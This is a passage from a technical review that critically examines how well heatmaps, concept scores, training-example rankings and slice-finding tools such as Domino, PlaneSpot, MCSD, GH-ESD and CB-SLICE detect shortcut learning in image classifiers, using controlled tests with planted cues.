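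They scored each heatmap by the fraction of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% most highlighted in the image. This score should be 0 for models trained without the cue and rise as models come to rely on it. They also measured the correlation between heatmaps of the same image with and without the cue, which should fall as reliance grows. Both measures used only images whose predicted class changed when the cue was added, up to 100 per test, so the cue mattered for every image scored. At 100%, however, some tests had no such images and gave no result.

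Sun and colleagues compared five methods on a ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates a counterfactual image. They also tested Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable network that makes a map for each disease and uses logistic regression on the maps to reach its diagnosis. The maps are therefore part of the decision rather than a later approximation to it.

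SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on the two measures. SHAP found the tag extremely well but did poorly on the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its use of patches, because one patch can completely cover a small tag but not a set of long thin lines. In their example images, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a form people could interpret. It had the best balance overall and was about as accurate as the ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned the cue, which fits the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found.

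Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". That is too strong for a test on one diagnosis, especially given SHAP's trouble with the lines. The experimenters had also added the cue themselves, so when they checked whether a heatmap highlighted it, they already knew which images contained it and where. And Attri-Net can't help an auditor who receives a finished model of another kind, because the developer has to build the classifier as an Attri-Net from the start.

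*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) gives a further reason for caution about both patch-based methods. It used synthetic data to test whether explanations reflect how the inputs led to the output or rationalise the output afterwards. LIME and SHAP were prone to rationalising, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations. The paper's proposed correction reduced the problem by only 1.8% on average.

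Zhou and colleagues suggest that before auditing a model, developers train another model that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check that their chosen tool highlights it. This test is sensible and would have ruled out several of these methods. Given the false alarms, developers should also try the tool on a model that ignores the cue. A tool that passes this test with a watermark may still fail with a different cue, as SHAP did.

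### Cues that are hard to see

The heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested did much worse with the blurred background. Even though the experimenters knew where the blur was, the heatmaps' similarity to the correct explanation was only 0.13 to 0.35. Guided backpropagation, the best method for the tag, scored lowest of the four methods on hand X-rays.

Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.13 to 0.21 reported elsewhere. The paper's text matches the low figures. Low similarity would also be unsurprising, because the blur covers the whole background, and a heatmap of scattered edges will not look like a large filled area even if some of those edges are in the right place.

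Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each kind of cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. The models still depended on the cue, so a good heatmap should have highlighted it at every level of visibility. SHAP did better with more visible watermarks, but the other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend. They point out that people need these tools most for the less visible cues.

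### Concept scores and training-example rankings

For concept scores on the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge bone age. A radiologist labelled 325 images for each concept. The team trained each concept's linear classifier 100 times to reduce the risk of a chance result, and added the planted cues as further concepts.

When the list of concepts included the cue, the scores showed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. The scores did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean models for any cue when the list contained only the six anatomical concepts. This is expected from a tool that tests each concept separately.

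The evidence is less clear for another of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusions, that concept scores are less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. Their false-alarm test found no significant difference between explanations of clean and shortcut models on images with the cue, but by their own definition, similar explanations in this test count against the method.

A concept score may also measure the wrong thing, because the linear classifier may separate examples with and without the concept by using a feature that tends to accompany it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on correlated features. For example, an auditor who tests for "chest drain" with examples from one hospital's intensive care unit might instead be measuring sensitivity to that unit's equipment.

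Some methods propose the concepts automatically, so in principle the user doesn't have to think of the cue. One of them, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments together. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the segmentation step would isolate the planted cues. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE pools segments from many images, so a quarter of the tags might still be enough to form a group, but a blurred background has little chance of becoming a concept this way.

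They ranked training examples using influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a test image would change if a given training image had more weight. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation for a large network, so they ran it on a linear model that approximates the network's outputs. On 150 test images, the rankings agreed well with those of two other methods (correlations of 0.88 and 0.76).

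When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for shortcut models than for clean ones. This held for all three cues, including the blur, which neither of the other two tools responded to. When the test image lacked the cue, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean models.

### What explanations reveal about unknown cues

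Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. They base this on the cause-for-concern measure, which compares shortcut and clean models' heatmaps of images without the cue. High values would support their conclusion.

For the tag, however, three of the four methods had similarity values of only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Their heatmaps for the shortcut models therefore looked quite different from those for the clean models, even though the images contained no tag. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the paper's conclusion. The pattern is the same for the blur, with 0.22 to 0.38 for the three methods and 0.64 to 0.71 for guided backpropagation.

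These low values don't show that the heatmaps would help, either. A value of 0.35 is a strong sign that something is wrong if the similarity between two clean models is typically 0.9, but if that similarity is also typically 0.35, the shortcut has made no difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five clean models per condition and could have compared them with one another, but they report no such comparison. Without it, we can't tell from the cause-for-concern values whether the heatmaps would help.

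The paper's practical advice holds even though its measure is weak, because even a real difference would not show a user that the tag was the cause. In its user study, participants who had not been told about the cue also did not conclusively reject the shortcut models.

In a direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) first object that the similarity scores are very hard to interpret. On a simple task with hearts and ovals, they compared an ideal heatmap method, which always highlights the planted stripe where it should, with heatmaps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, against 1.000 for the ideal method. On the cause-for-concern measure, the two scored 0.996 and 0.991. Because noise scores nearly as well as a perfect explanation, these measures are of little use without a baseline for each kind of image.

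Their alternative measures how much information an explanation carries about whether it came from a shortcut model. Suppose an auditor gets an explanation from a shortcut model or a clean model with equal probability. Before looking at it, the auditor needs one bit of information to know which kind of model produced it. The average amount of this information that the explanation supplies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, *D*_JS, between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if shortcut and clean models produce each explanation equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same explanation.

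Nobody can calculate *D*_JS directly for something as complicated as a heatmap, so Cardozo and colleagues train a classifier to guess the type of model from the explanation. Its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − *D*_JS + *D*_KL

where *D*_KL is a penalty, never negative, for the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. For a perfect classifier the penalty is 0 and the loss gives *D*_JS exactly. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this, so Cardozo and colleagues report their accuracy instead and call it the explainer divergence score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike the similarity scores, it means the same thing for every kind of explanation.

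The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three cues, for all images and for the hardest group, which is images that lack the cue and belong to classes it does not point to.

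| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest group | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | 0.717–0.831 | 0.590–0.689 | 0.987–1.00 | 0.984–1.00 |
| Training-example ranking | 0.795–0.887 | 0.707–0.860 | 0.675–0.867 | 0.615–0.844 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.707–0.744 | 0.578–0.652 | 0.569–0.720 | 0.562–0.636 |

The most striking result came from the heatmaps of 3D shapes. For images that had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, the classifier identified the type of model at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues say that these heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use. The result also partly supplies the comparison that Adebayo and colleagues left out. The classifier was tested on models it had not been trained on, so differences between clean models could only make its task harder.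 The shortcut must therefore have changed the heatmaps consistently across training runs.

But the experiment does not fully support the paper's subtitle, which is that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from 140 models that the experimenters had already labelled as shortcut or clean, and all the shortcut models had the same cue as the ones in the test. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An engineer with a single suspicious model can't train such a classifier unless she already has a cue in mind to plant in other models. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it detects reliance on noise. Even if it did, it would not identify which shortcut a model uses. The classifier might also be detecting a side effect of training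 on altered images rather than reliance on the cue.

### Newer methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made it easier to confirm a suspected shortcut, including one that people can't see. Most of the new methods still require the user to specify the suspected shortcut, so the earlier conclusion about unknown cues also applies to them.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average heatmap scores over named parts of the image, such as "eyes" or "mane", and then over many images. They planted a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. Once 15% of the zebras had the watermark, the method clearly ranked it among the most important of twelve parts. The difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked test images became a clear sign of the shortcut much later. It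 was still only about 3.6 percentage points with 25% of the zebras marked, and eventually reached 50 points, when the network called every unmarked animal a horse.

The watermark was equally conspicuous in every version of this test, so its growing importance must reflect something the networks had learned. This suggests that averaging over many heatmaps can recover a signal that is hard to see in one, but the user has to know what to average over. The original list of twelve zebra parts, which Hinns and Martens had drawn up with ChatGPT's help, did not include a watermark, so an auditor using that list would have had no score for the cue. They replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment.

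Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, deal with attributes that have no visible mark, such as a patient's sex in a brain scan. Their method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one being audited, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks regions of the images by their average heatmap score. If the sex predictor's ranking is more similar to the audited model's than to the balanced model's, the audited model probably uses features related to sex.

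They tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. The correlations were stable across training runs and varied with the strength of the link between sex and the label in the training data. The balanced model improves on a single heatmap by providing a comparison. But the auditor needs the training data with the suspected attribute labelled, and has to train two more models for each suspected attribute.

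Counterfactual images can also test whether a classifier relies on a specific suspected shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a classifier for fluid around the lungs, trained on data in which the diagnosis was linked to the view from which the X-ray was taken. When this link was strongest, changing only the view with an image generator altered the classifier's answers at a rate of 0.593. After the researchers added such altered images to the training data, the rate fell to 0.115. The test does not need an unbiased set of real X-rays, but it can only change recorded variables.

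*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls the detection of spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods, including sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

An automated investigator comes closest to a real test with an unknown cue. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model access to an image classifier and asked it to find which visual attributes the classifier depends on, without telling it what to look for. The agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and observes how the classifier's scores change. It then checks its conclusion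 on new images, some with the attribute and some without. If the scores don't differ as predicted between the two groups, it starts again. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most runs took two to four.

The agent was tested on 130 classifiers with 18 types of dependence, such as colour, background or the sex of the person in the picture. Its results improved with repeated checking and were better than those of agents that stopped at their first conclusion. It also found dependences in existing models, including an object detector, YOLOv8, that relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a version using one of today's far more capable models would probably do better.

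This is better evidence about unknown cues than any heatmap experiment, because the agent must describe the cue and test it by intervention. A conspicuous watermark that doesn't affect the classifier should fail that test, but many heatmaps would still highlight it.

However, the benchmark's shortcuts were built into its classifiers rather than learned. Each classifier combines an object detector with a separate attribute detector, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. The shortcut is therefore well defined and easy to name, whereas a trained network may rely on a texture or scanner artefact that nobody would think to describe. All 130 classifiers also have a planted shortcut, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

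## Controlled tests of slice finders

Slice finders start from a model's errors, so they can search for shortcuts that the user hasn't named in advance. In the largest test with planted slices, the best tool found only 36% of them. For the slices that shortcuts produce, sorting the model's errors by type worked better than that tool's clustering.

### How Domino works

Domino needs a labelled dataset and a model's predictions on it, but no access to the model's internals. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed it to work in three steps, which they call embed, slice and describe.

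The first step turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, which gives an image and a matching text similar embeddings. CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so the team trained separate embeddings for them on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

The second step sorts the inputs into groups. Domino assumes that every input belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. It then adjusts the groups until they make the actual data as probable as possible. For an input with embedding *z*, true label *y* and predicted label *ŷ*, the quantity to maximise is

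Σ_*j* P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · P(*y* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

where the sum runs over the groups *j*. (Domino maximises the sum of the logarithms of this quantity over all inputs.) The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. If γ is low, the members of a group resemble each other, but the model may do perfectly well on them. If it is high, the groups contain many errors but may have nothing else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10.

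Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones where the model's predictions differ most from the labels. Suppose 90% of the X-rays in a group show a collapsed lung, but the model predicts a collapsed lung in only 20% of them. The difference is |0.2 − 0.9| for "collapsed lung" plus |0.8 − 0.1| for "normal", or 1.4 out of a possible 2, so this group would rank high.

The third step looks for a phrase that describes each group. Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members to get *g*, and averages the embeddings of the group's most common class to get *c*. It then scores each phrase in a prepared list by

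score = *t* · (*g* − *c*)

where *t* is the phrase's embedding. Subtracting *c* removes what all collapsed lungs have in common, so that the best phrase describes what is unusual about this group and not just "collapsed lung".

### How the other tools differ

GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot all use the audited model's own representation of each input instead of an external embedding. GEORGE compresses this representation to very few dimensions and clusters the inputs of each class separately.

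Spotlight moves a spherical region through the representation to find where the model's average loss is highest, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. The loss is large when the model is confidently wrong. A minimum size stops the region from shrinking onto a handful of bad errors. As Eyuboglu and colleagues point out, the loss doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, so Spotlight can put both in one group. Domino models labels and predictions separately, so its groups tend to contain a single type of error.

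Barlow uses a decision tree, which splits the inputs by a series of thresholds on single features. Each final branch of the tree is a candidate group. The features come from a second network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.

Plumb and colleagues built PlaneSpot on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It reduces the model's representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large groups with high error rates.

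### Domino's benchmark and the confusion matrix

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings, of which 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier tools identified at most 23%.

Domino's descriptions of slices were tested only on photographs. Domino ranked the exact name of the slice first in 35% of settings. The name or a synonym came first for 41% of correlation slices, 39% of mislabelled slices and 35% of rare slices, and was among the top ten phrases for 49% to 57%, depending on the type of slice.

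This result is fairly impressive because the list contained thousands of phrases, but Domino can only choose a name that is on the list. For one photograph dataset, the list came from the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For the other, which contains faces, an expert supplied templates such as "a photo of a … woman" and a language model filled in the blanks. An odd texture left by one scanner would probably not appear on any such list, so Domino could at best group the affected images, and the user would have to work out what they share.

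The most important result for shortcuts is that, in photographs, a very simple baseline beat Domino's clustering step on correlation slices, the type closest to shortcuts. The baseline, which Eyuboglu and colleagues included as a "slice finder", groups inputs only by the cells of the confusion matrix, a table that counts inputs by their true and predicted labels. For a yes-or-no question, these groups are true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The baseline also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and brain recordings. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, Domino's clustering step did best, with a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

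This is less surprising given how experimenters define a correlation slice. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the planted slice was the 200 on which the drain and the diagnosis do not match. A model that uses only the drain gets exactly those 200 wrong. Every false positive is a normal X-ray with a drain, and every false negative is a collapsed lung without one. Any ten errors therefore belong to the planted slice, so the precision-at-10 is 1.0 even without clustering.

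The same holds to a lesser degree if the model relies only partly on the drain. If it gets half of the 200 and 5% of the other 800 wrong, it makes 140 errors, of which 100 (71%) belong to the slice. A tool would have to score above 0.71 on this model for its clustering to improve on a plain list of errors.

A high precision-at-10 on correlation slices is therefore weak evidence that a tool helps people discover shortcuts. The score measures whether the returned images belong to the slice, and nearly all errors do when the shortcut is strong. Recognising that the false positives all have drains is harder, and neither the confusion matrix nor the clustering does that for the user. Domino's description step is meant to do this, so the 41% is probably more relevant to shortcuts than the 36%.

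Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that when a correlation is strong, inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough. This takes almost no effort and is close to how the radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team noticed the drains. An auditor should look through each class's false positives and false negatives before using anything more complicated.

In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests with trained models and photographs, embeddings from both CLIP and an image-only network beat the audited model's own representation by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, which is more encouraging for tools that read the model's own representation. The researchers think this is because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it internally. The model's representation is therefore likely to contain the information a slice finder needs to detect a shortcut,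 whereas a model that does badly on a rare subclass may never have learned to distinguish that subclass from others.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found slice discovery particularly difficult when the planted correlation was weak, and they left this problem for future work. They also warn that Domino could give developers a false sense of security if it misses slices on which a model fails.

### From synthetic shapes to photographs

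SpotCheck, the benchmark of coloured shapes, is stricter than precision-at-10 because it also scores coverage. Plumb and colleagues ran four slice finders on 100 configurations, each with one to three planted slices. They then ran the same tools on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, using only the 65 configurations in which the models had learned every intended slice.

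| Tool | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

PlaneSpot found nearly nine in ten of the planted slices among the shapes, but fewer than half among the photographs. The thresholds were looser for photographs (0.5 instead of 0.8), so the real drop is larger than the one in the table. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on photographs could be due to chance, since each rate has a standard error of 0.05.

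Photographs are harder for several reasons. A tool could group them by many properties other than the planted one. The models probably also have failure slices that nobody planted, and a tool gets no credit for returning one of those. The experimenters also had no good way to tune each tool for photographs. Plumb and colleagues caution against treating the SpotCheck rates as estimates for realistic data.

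The tools' ranking also changed, with Spotlight ahead of Domino on shapes but far behind it on photographs. Further experiments traced part of this to Domino's use of CLIP, which probably suits photographs better than drawings of squares because photographs are closer to its training data. A tool's rank on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. The embedding also mattered on simulated X-ray models, where Eyuboglu and colleagues got a mean precision-at-10 of 0.765 with an embedding trained on X-rays and reports, against 0.695 with the best image-only one.

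The excellent false discovery rates overstate the tools' reliability. Each tool could return ten groups, ordered by importance. Plumb and colleagues counted false discoveries only among the groups needed to reach the tool's discovery rate, because they had deliberately allowed more groups than necessary. An auditor doesn't know how many slices there are, so she can't tell where to stop reading. If she inspected all ten groups, she could find many more that match no planted slice.

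### What lowers the discovery rate

Both sets of experiments varied the planted slices to see which ones the tools miss. The slices came from mislabelled training images, not shortcuts, so the exact rates may be different for shortcuts. But the problems below come mostly from how the tools form groups, so they probably affect shortcuts too.

**Several slices at once.** As the number of slices rose from one to three, every tool found a smaller fraction of them and had a higher false discovery rate. The pattern was broadly the same on photographs after Plumb and colleagues held the slices' specificity constant. They point out that Domino's benchmark plants only one failure per model, so its results may be too optimistic for real models, which can have many. The number of slices also affects which tool is best. Domino found more slices than PlaneSpot in photograph models with a single broad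 slice, but fewer in those with several.

Plumb and colleagues cite work in which fixing one failure often made a model worse on others. If a tool reports only some of a model's shortcuts, repairing those might therefore strengthen the model's reliance on the ones the tool missed.

**Narrow slices.** A slice defined by seven features, such as small orange circles beside striped orange squares on a grey background, contains fewer images than one defined by five. On images of shapes, every tool except Spotlight was worse at finding the narrower slices. On photographs, all four tools were worse at finding combinations, such as elephants with people, than single categories, such as zebras. This is a concern for finding shortcuts, because a strong shortcut fails on images that are exceptions to the usual pattern, and there may be few of them.

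All four tools were also less likely to find slices defined by position (whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture) than slices defined by other features. The kind of feature affected PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the audited model's own representation, less than Domino and Barlow, which use an external one. An external network may not represent the property that the audited model responds to.

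Plumb and colleagues also looked at where the images in each missed slice ended up. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in groups that merged two or more planted slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other three tools. PlaneSpot put 42% in groups with too many images from outside any slice. Spotlight was the only tool that often left images out of every group (13%), which is expected because it doesn't divide up the whole dataset.

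Merging slices hides them even when every image in the group is a genuine failure. Suppose a tool puts two planted slices of 50 images each into one group of 100. The group's precision for each slice is 0.5, which fails the threshold for shapes. A user would see two unrelated kinds of failure mixed together and might not recognise either. Under the laxer threshold for photographs, the same group would barely count as a discovery of both.

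The merging would have been unavoidable if the model's representation didn't separate the slices. To check, Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten configurations with the most merging. In eight of them, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering algorithm had merged slices that were separate in the map. In maps of several real datasets, they also found that some known failure slices formed small or oddly shaped clusters, which a standard algorithm is unlikely to return. This suggests that letting people look at the map directly may work better than automatic clustering, but they had not tested that systematically.

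Like Spotlight, the other three tools depended heavily on their settings. On the 20 configurations set aside for tuning, Domino's discovery rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on the setting γ. PlaneSpot's ranged from 0.57 with no weight on the model's confidence to 0.95 with the best weight, and Barlow's ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 depending on the depth of its tree.

Because the experimenters tuned the tools knowing the correct answers, the SpotCheck rates are close to an upper limit on what an auditor could expect from the same tools on the same data. There may not be a single best setting, since the two Spotlight settings that did equally well on average differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow slices. An auditor might need several runs with different settings to find both kinds in one model, and each run would produce more groups to inspect.

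### Newer tools

Three tools from 2025 and 2026 have better reported results than these. Their rankings need some caution because each tool ranks first in its own paper, as Domino and PlaneSpot did in theirs. This can happen without dishonesty, since researchers naturally choose tests that suit the problem their tool was built for, and they know best how to tune their own method.

#### MCSD

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* introduces MCSD, which searches directly for a group that has both a high loss and a high degree of resemblance among its members. It first links each input to its nearest neighbours in an embedding. It then gives each input *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

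Σ_*i* *wᵢ* *lᵢ* + λ Σ_*i* Σ_*j* *wᵢ* *wⱼ* *q*_ij

where *lᵢ* is the model's loss on input *i*, and *q*_ij is 1 if *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a fixed fraction of the dataset. The first term favours inputs that the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours inputs that are neighbours of each other. The inputs with the largest weights form the group. To find another, the user removes the first group and runs the search again.

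The paper compares MCSD with three other tools on the 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 by type of slice.

| Tool | Correlation | Rare subclass | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

MCSD is clearly ahead on all three slice types. But both MCSD and Domino do worst on correlation slices, and the comparison leaves out the confusion matrix, which had beaten Domino on these slices. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how close a plain list of errors would have come to MCSD's 0.47.

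PlaneSpot comes last on every type here, although it came first in Plumb and colleagues' tests on both shapes and photographs. The benchmarks differ in how they plant slices, how badly the models fail on them and how they score a find, and any of these differences could explain the change in ranking. A single benchmark is therefore not enough to choose a slice finder.

#### GH-ESD

*GH-ESD* replaces clustering with a generate-and-test method. A large language model reads a short description of the task and lists hypotheses about when a model might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A second model, which handles both images and text, writes captions for a sample of the data, and these captions are used to generate more hypotheses. The second model then estimates the probability that each hypothesis applies to each object in every image. The tool keeps a hypothesis only if the audited model's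 error rate rises with this probability. In one example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

The main test uses real failures of object detectors, not planted ones. Three senior researchers studied the detectors' errors and defined 21 slices, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices and to another 21 for a related task. The test replaces every prediction outside the slices with the correct answer, so no unlisted failures remain. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches for combinations of descriptive tags on which a model does badly.

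GH-ESD produced far fewer groups than HiBug2. Of its 102 hypotheses, 74% related to one of the experts' slices, and these covered 90% of the slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, too many to inspect by hand. Of these, 36% were related, and they covered 71% of the slices. However, the language model that generated GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged whether hypotheses were related, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

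Hypotheses based on the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 on their own, while those based on the data reached only 0.21. The tool therefore works mainly by listing familiar difficulties and checking them. Automating this is useful because a language model can list far more possibilities than most auditors would. But the experts defined the slices by looking at errors and describing what they recognised, so the benchmark contains only failures that people can readily put into words. The tool would have to find an unknown shortcut, such as a hospital's tag or a scanner artefact, through the weaker data-based hypotheses. The paper acknowledges that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and that a failure can go undetected if the evaluation data contain few examples of it.

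The paper also tests GH-ESD on planted shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset, experimenters pasted birds onto photographs of land or water so that the background usually matches the type of bird. The failure slices are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. GH-ESD and Domino both scored a perfect 1.00 on this dataset. On NICO++, where the researchers linked objects to contexts with a strength of 75%, 90% or 95%, GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69 and Domino 0.24 to 0.27. In this form, Waterbirds is evidently too easy to distinguish good tools from poor ones.

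#### CB-SLICE

Waterbirds was hard in the tests that Konforti and colleagues published in 2026. The table shows precision-at-10 for four existing tools on an ordinary network. The last row shows the team's own tool, CB-SLICE, on two versions of a special kind of network. Besides Waterbirds, the datasets are faces (CelebA), cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors (MetaShift), and pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add (MNIST-Sum).

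| Tool | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78–0.83 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.95–1.00 |

Domino's score on Waterbirds was 1.00 in one paper and 0.53 in the other. One likely reason is the difference in test data. In the official validation set, the background does not predict the type of bird, so there are plenty of waterbirds on land. Konforti and colleagues resampled the data to make the correlation as strong as in training, which left only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. Their setup is closer to that of an auditor whose test data come from the same source as the training data. Konforti and colleagues also set the number of groups by a standard rule that gave Domino only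 four, although it normally fits 25 before choosing the worst.

Even 0.53 overstates what a user would have received, because it covers only the ten top-ranked images. Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole matching group belonged to the planted slice. For Domino on Waterbirds it was 0.05, while a random group would have averaged about 0.03.

The comparison again omits the confusion matrix, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of its precision. The ordinary network correctly classified 83.2% of the 155 landbirds on water and 99.4% of the 2,722 on land. It therefore misclassified about 42 landbirds, 26 of them on water. By the same calculation, it misclassified about 41 waterbirds, 11 of them on land. Ten random errors from each class would have an average precision of about 0.44. Domino did somewhat better than this, but GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight did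 worse, so on this test an auditor would have been better off looking through the misclassified birds than using any of those three tools.

CB-SLICE did much better than the estimated baseline, scoring 0.83 on a network where the baseline is about 0.53. It works only on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a set of human-defined concepts, such as "black bill", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept and measures how much the output changes, to find the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers. It then clusters the misclassified inputs by their scores on these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership.

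These scores only partly measure how well CB-SLICE finds unknown cues, because the list of concepts included the planted attributes. For Waterbirds, the researchers added four backgrounds (forest, bamboo forest, lake and ocean) to 112 concepts about the birds themselves. For MNIST-Sum, they coloured most pairs of ones red, and "red" was one of only nine concepts. The MetaShift concepts included "indoor" and "outdoor". CB-SLICE still had to identify which concepts caused the errors, but somebody had already thought of the right one and labelled it in the training data. If the engineer with the knee X-rays had not thought of hospital tags, her model would have no concept for them, and CB-SLICE could not name them.

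Access to the labels doesn't fully explain the results. Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 the correct concept labels too, and it reached only 0.25 on Waterbirds. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, which removes the thousands of correctly classified images that can hide a small slice. CB-SLICE also returned ten groups on Waterbirds, while Domino returned four. Because precision-at-10 counts only the best match for each slice, returning more groups gives a tool more chances to find a good match.

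CB-SLICE's descriptions can also correct an auditor's assumptions. In one group, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds. CB-SLICE attributed these errors mainly to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted for the birds. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds, so the model used size as a second cue alongside the background, although nobody had planted it. The water background was the obvious explanation for the errors, but the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

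## Controlled tests of heatmap clustering and synthesised images

A slice finder can reveal a shortcut only through errors in the data the auditor has. Clustering heatmaps doesn't require errors, and synthesising images doesn't require data containing the cue, so both could in principle find shortcuts that slice finders miss. In tests with planted shortcuts, both have worked on simple, distinctive cues. But the experimenters usually had information that an auditor lacks, such as the identity of the cue or a clean copy of the model.

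### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. SpRAy first computes a heatmap *hᵢ* for every image, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. It then measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example by

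*s*_ij = exp(−‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls as the heatmaps differ more. Users often keep only the similarities between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours, and set the rest to 0.

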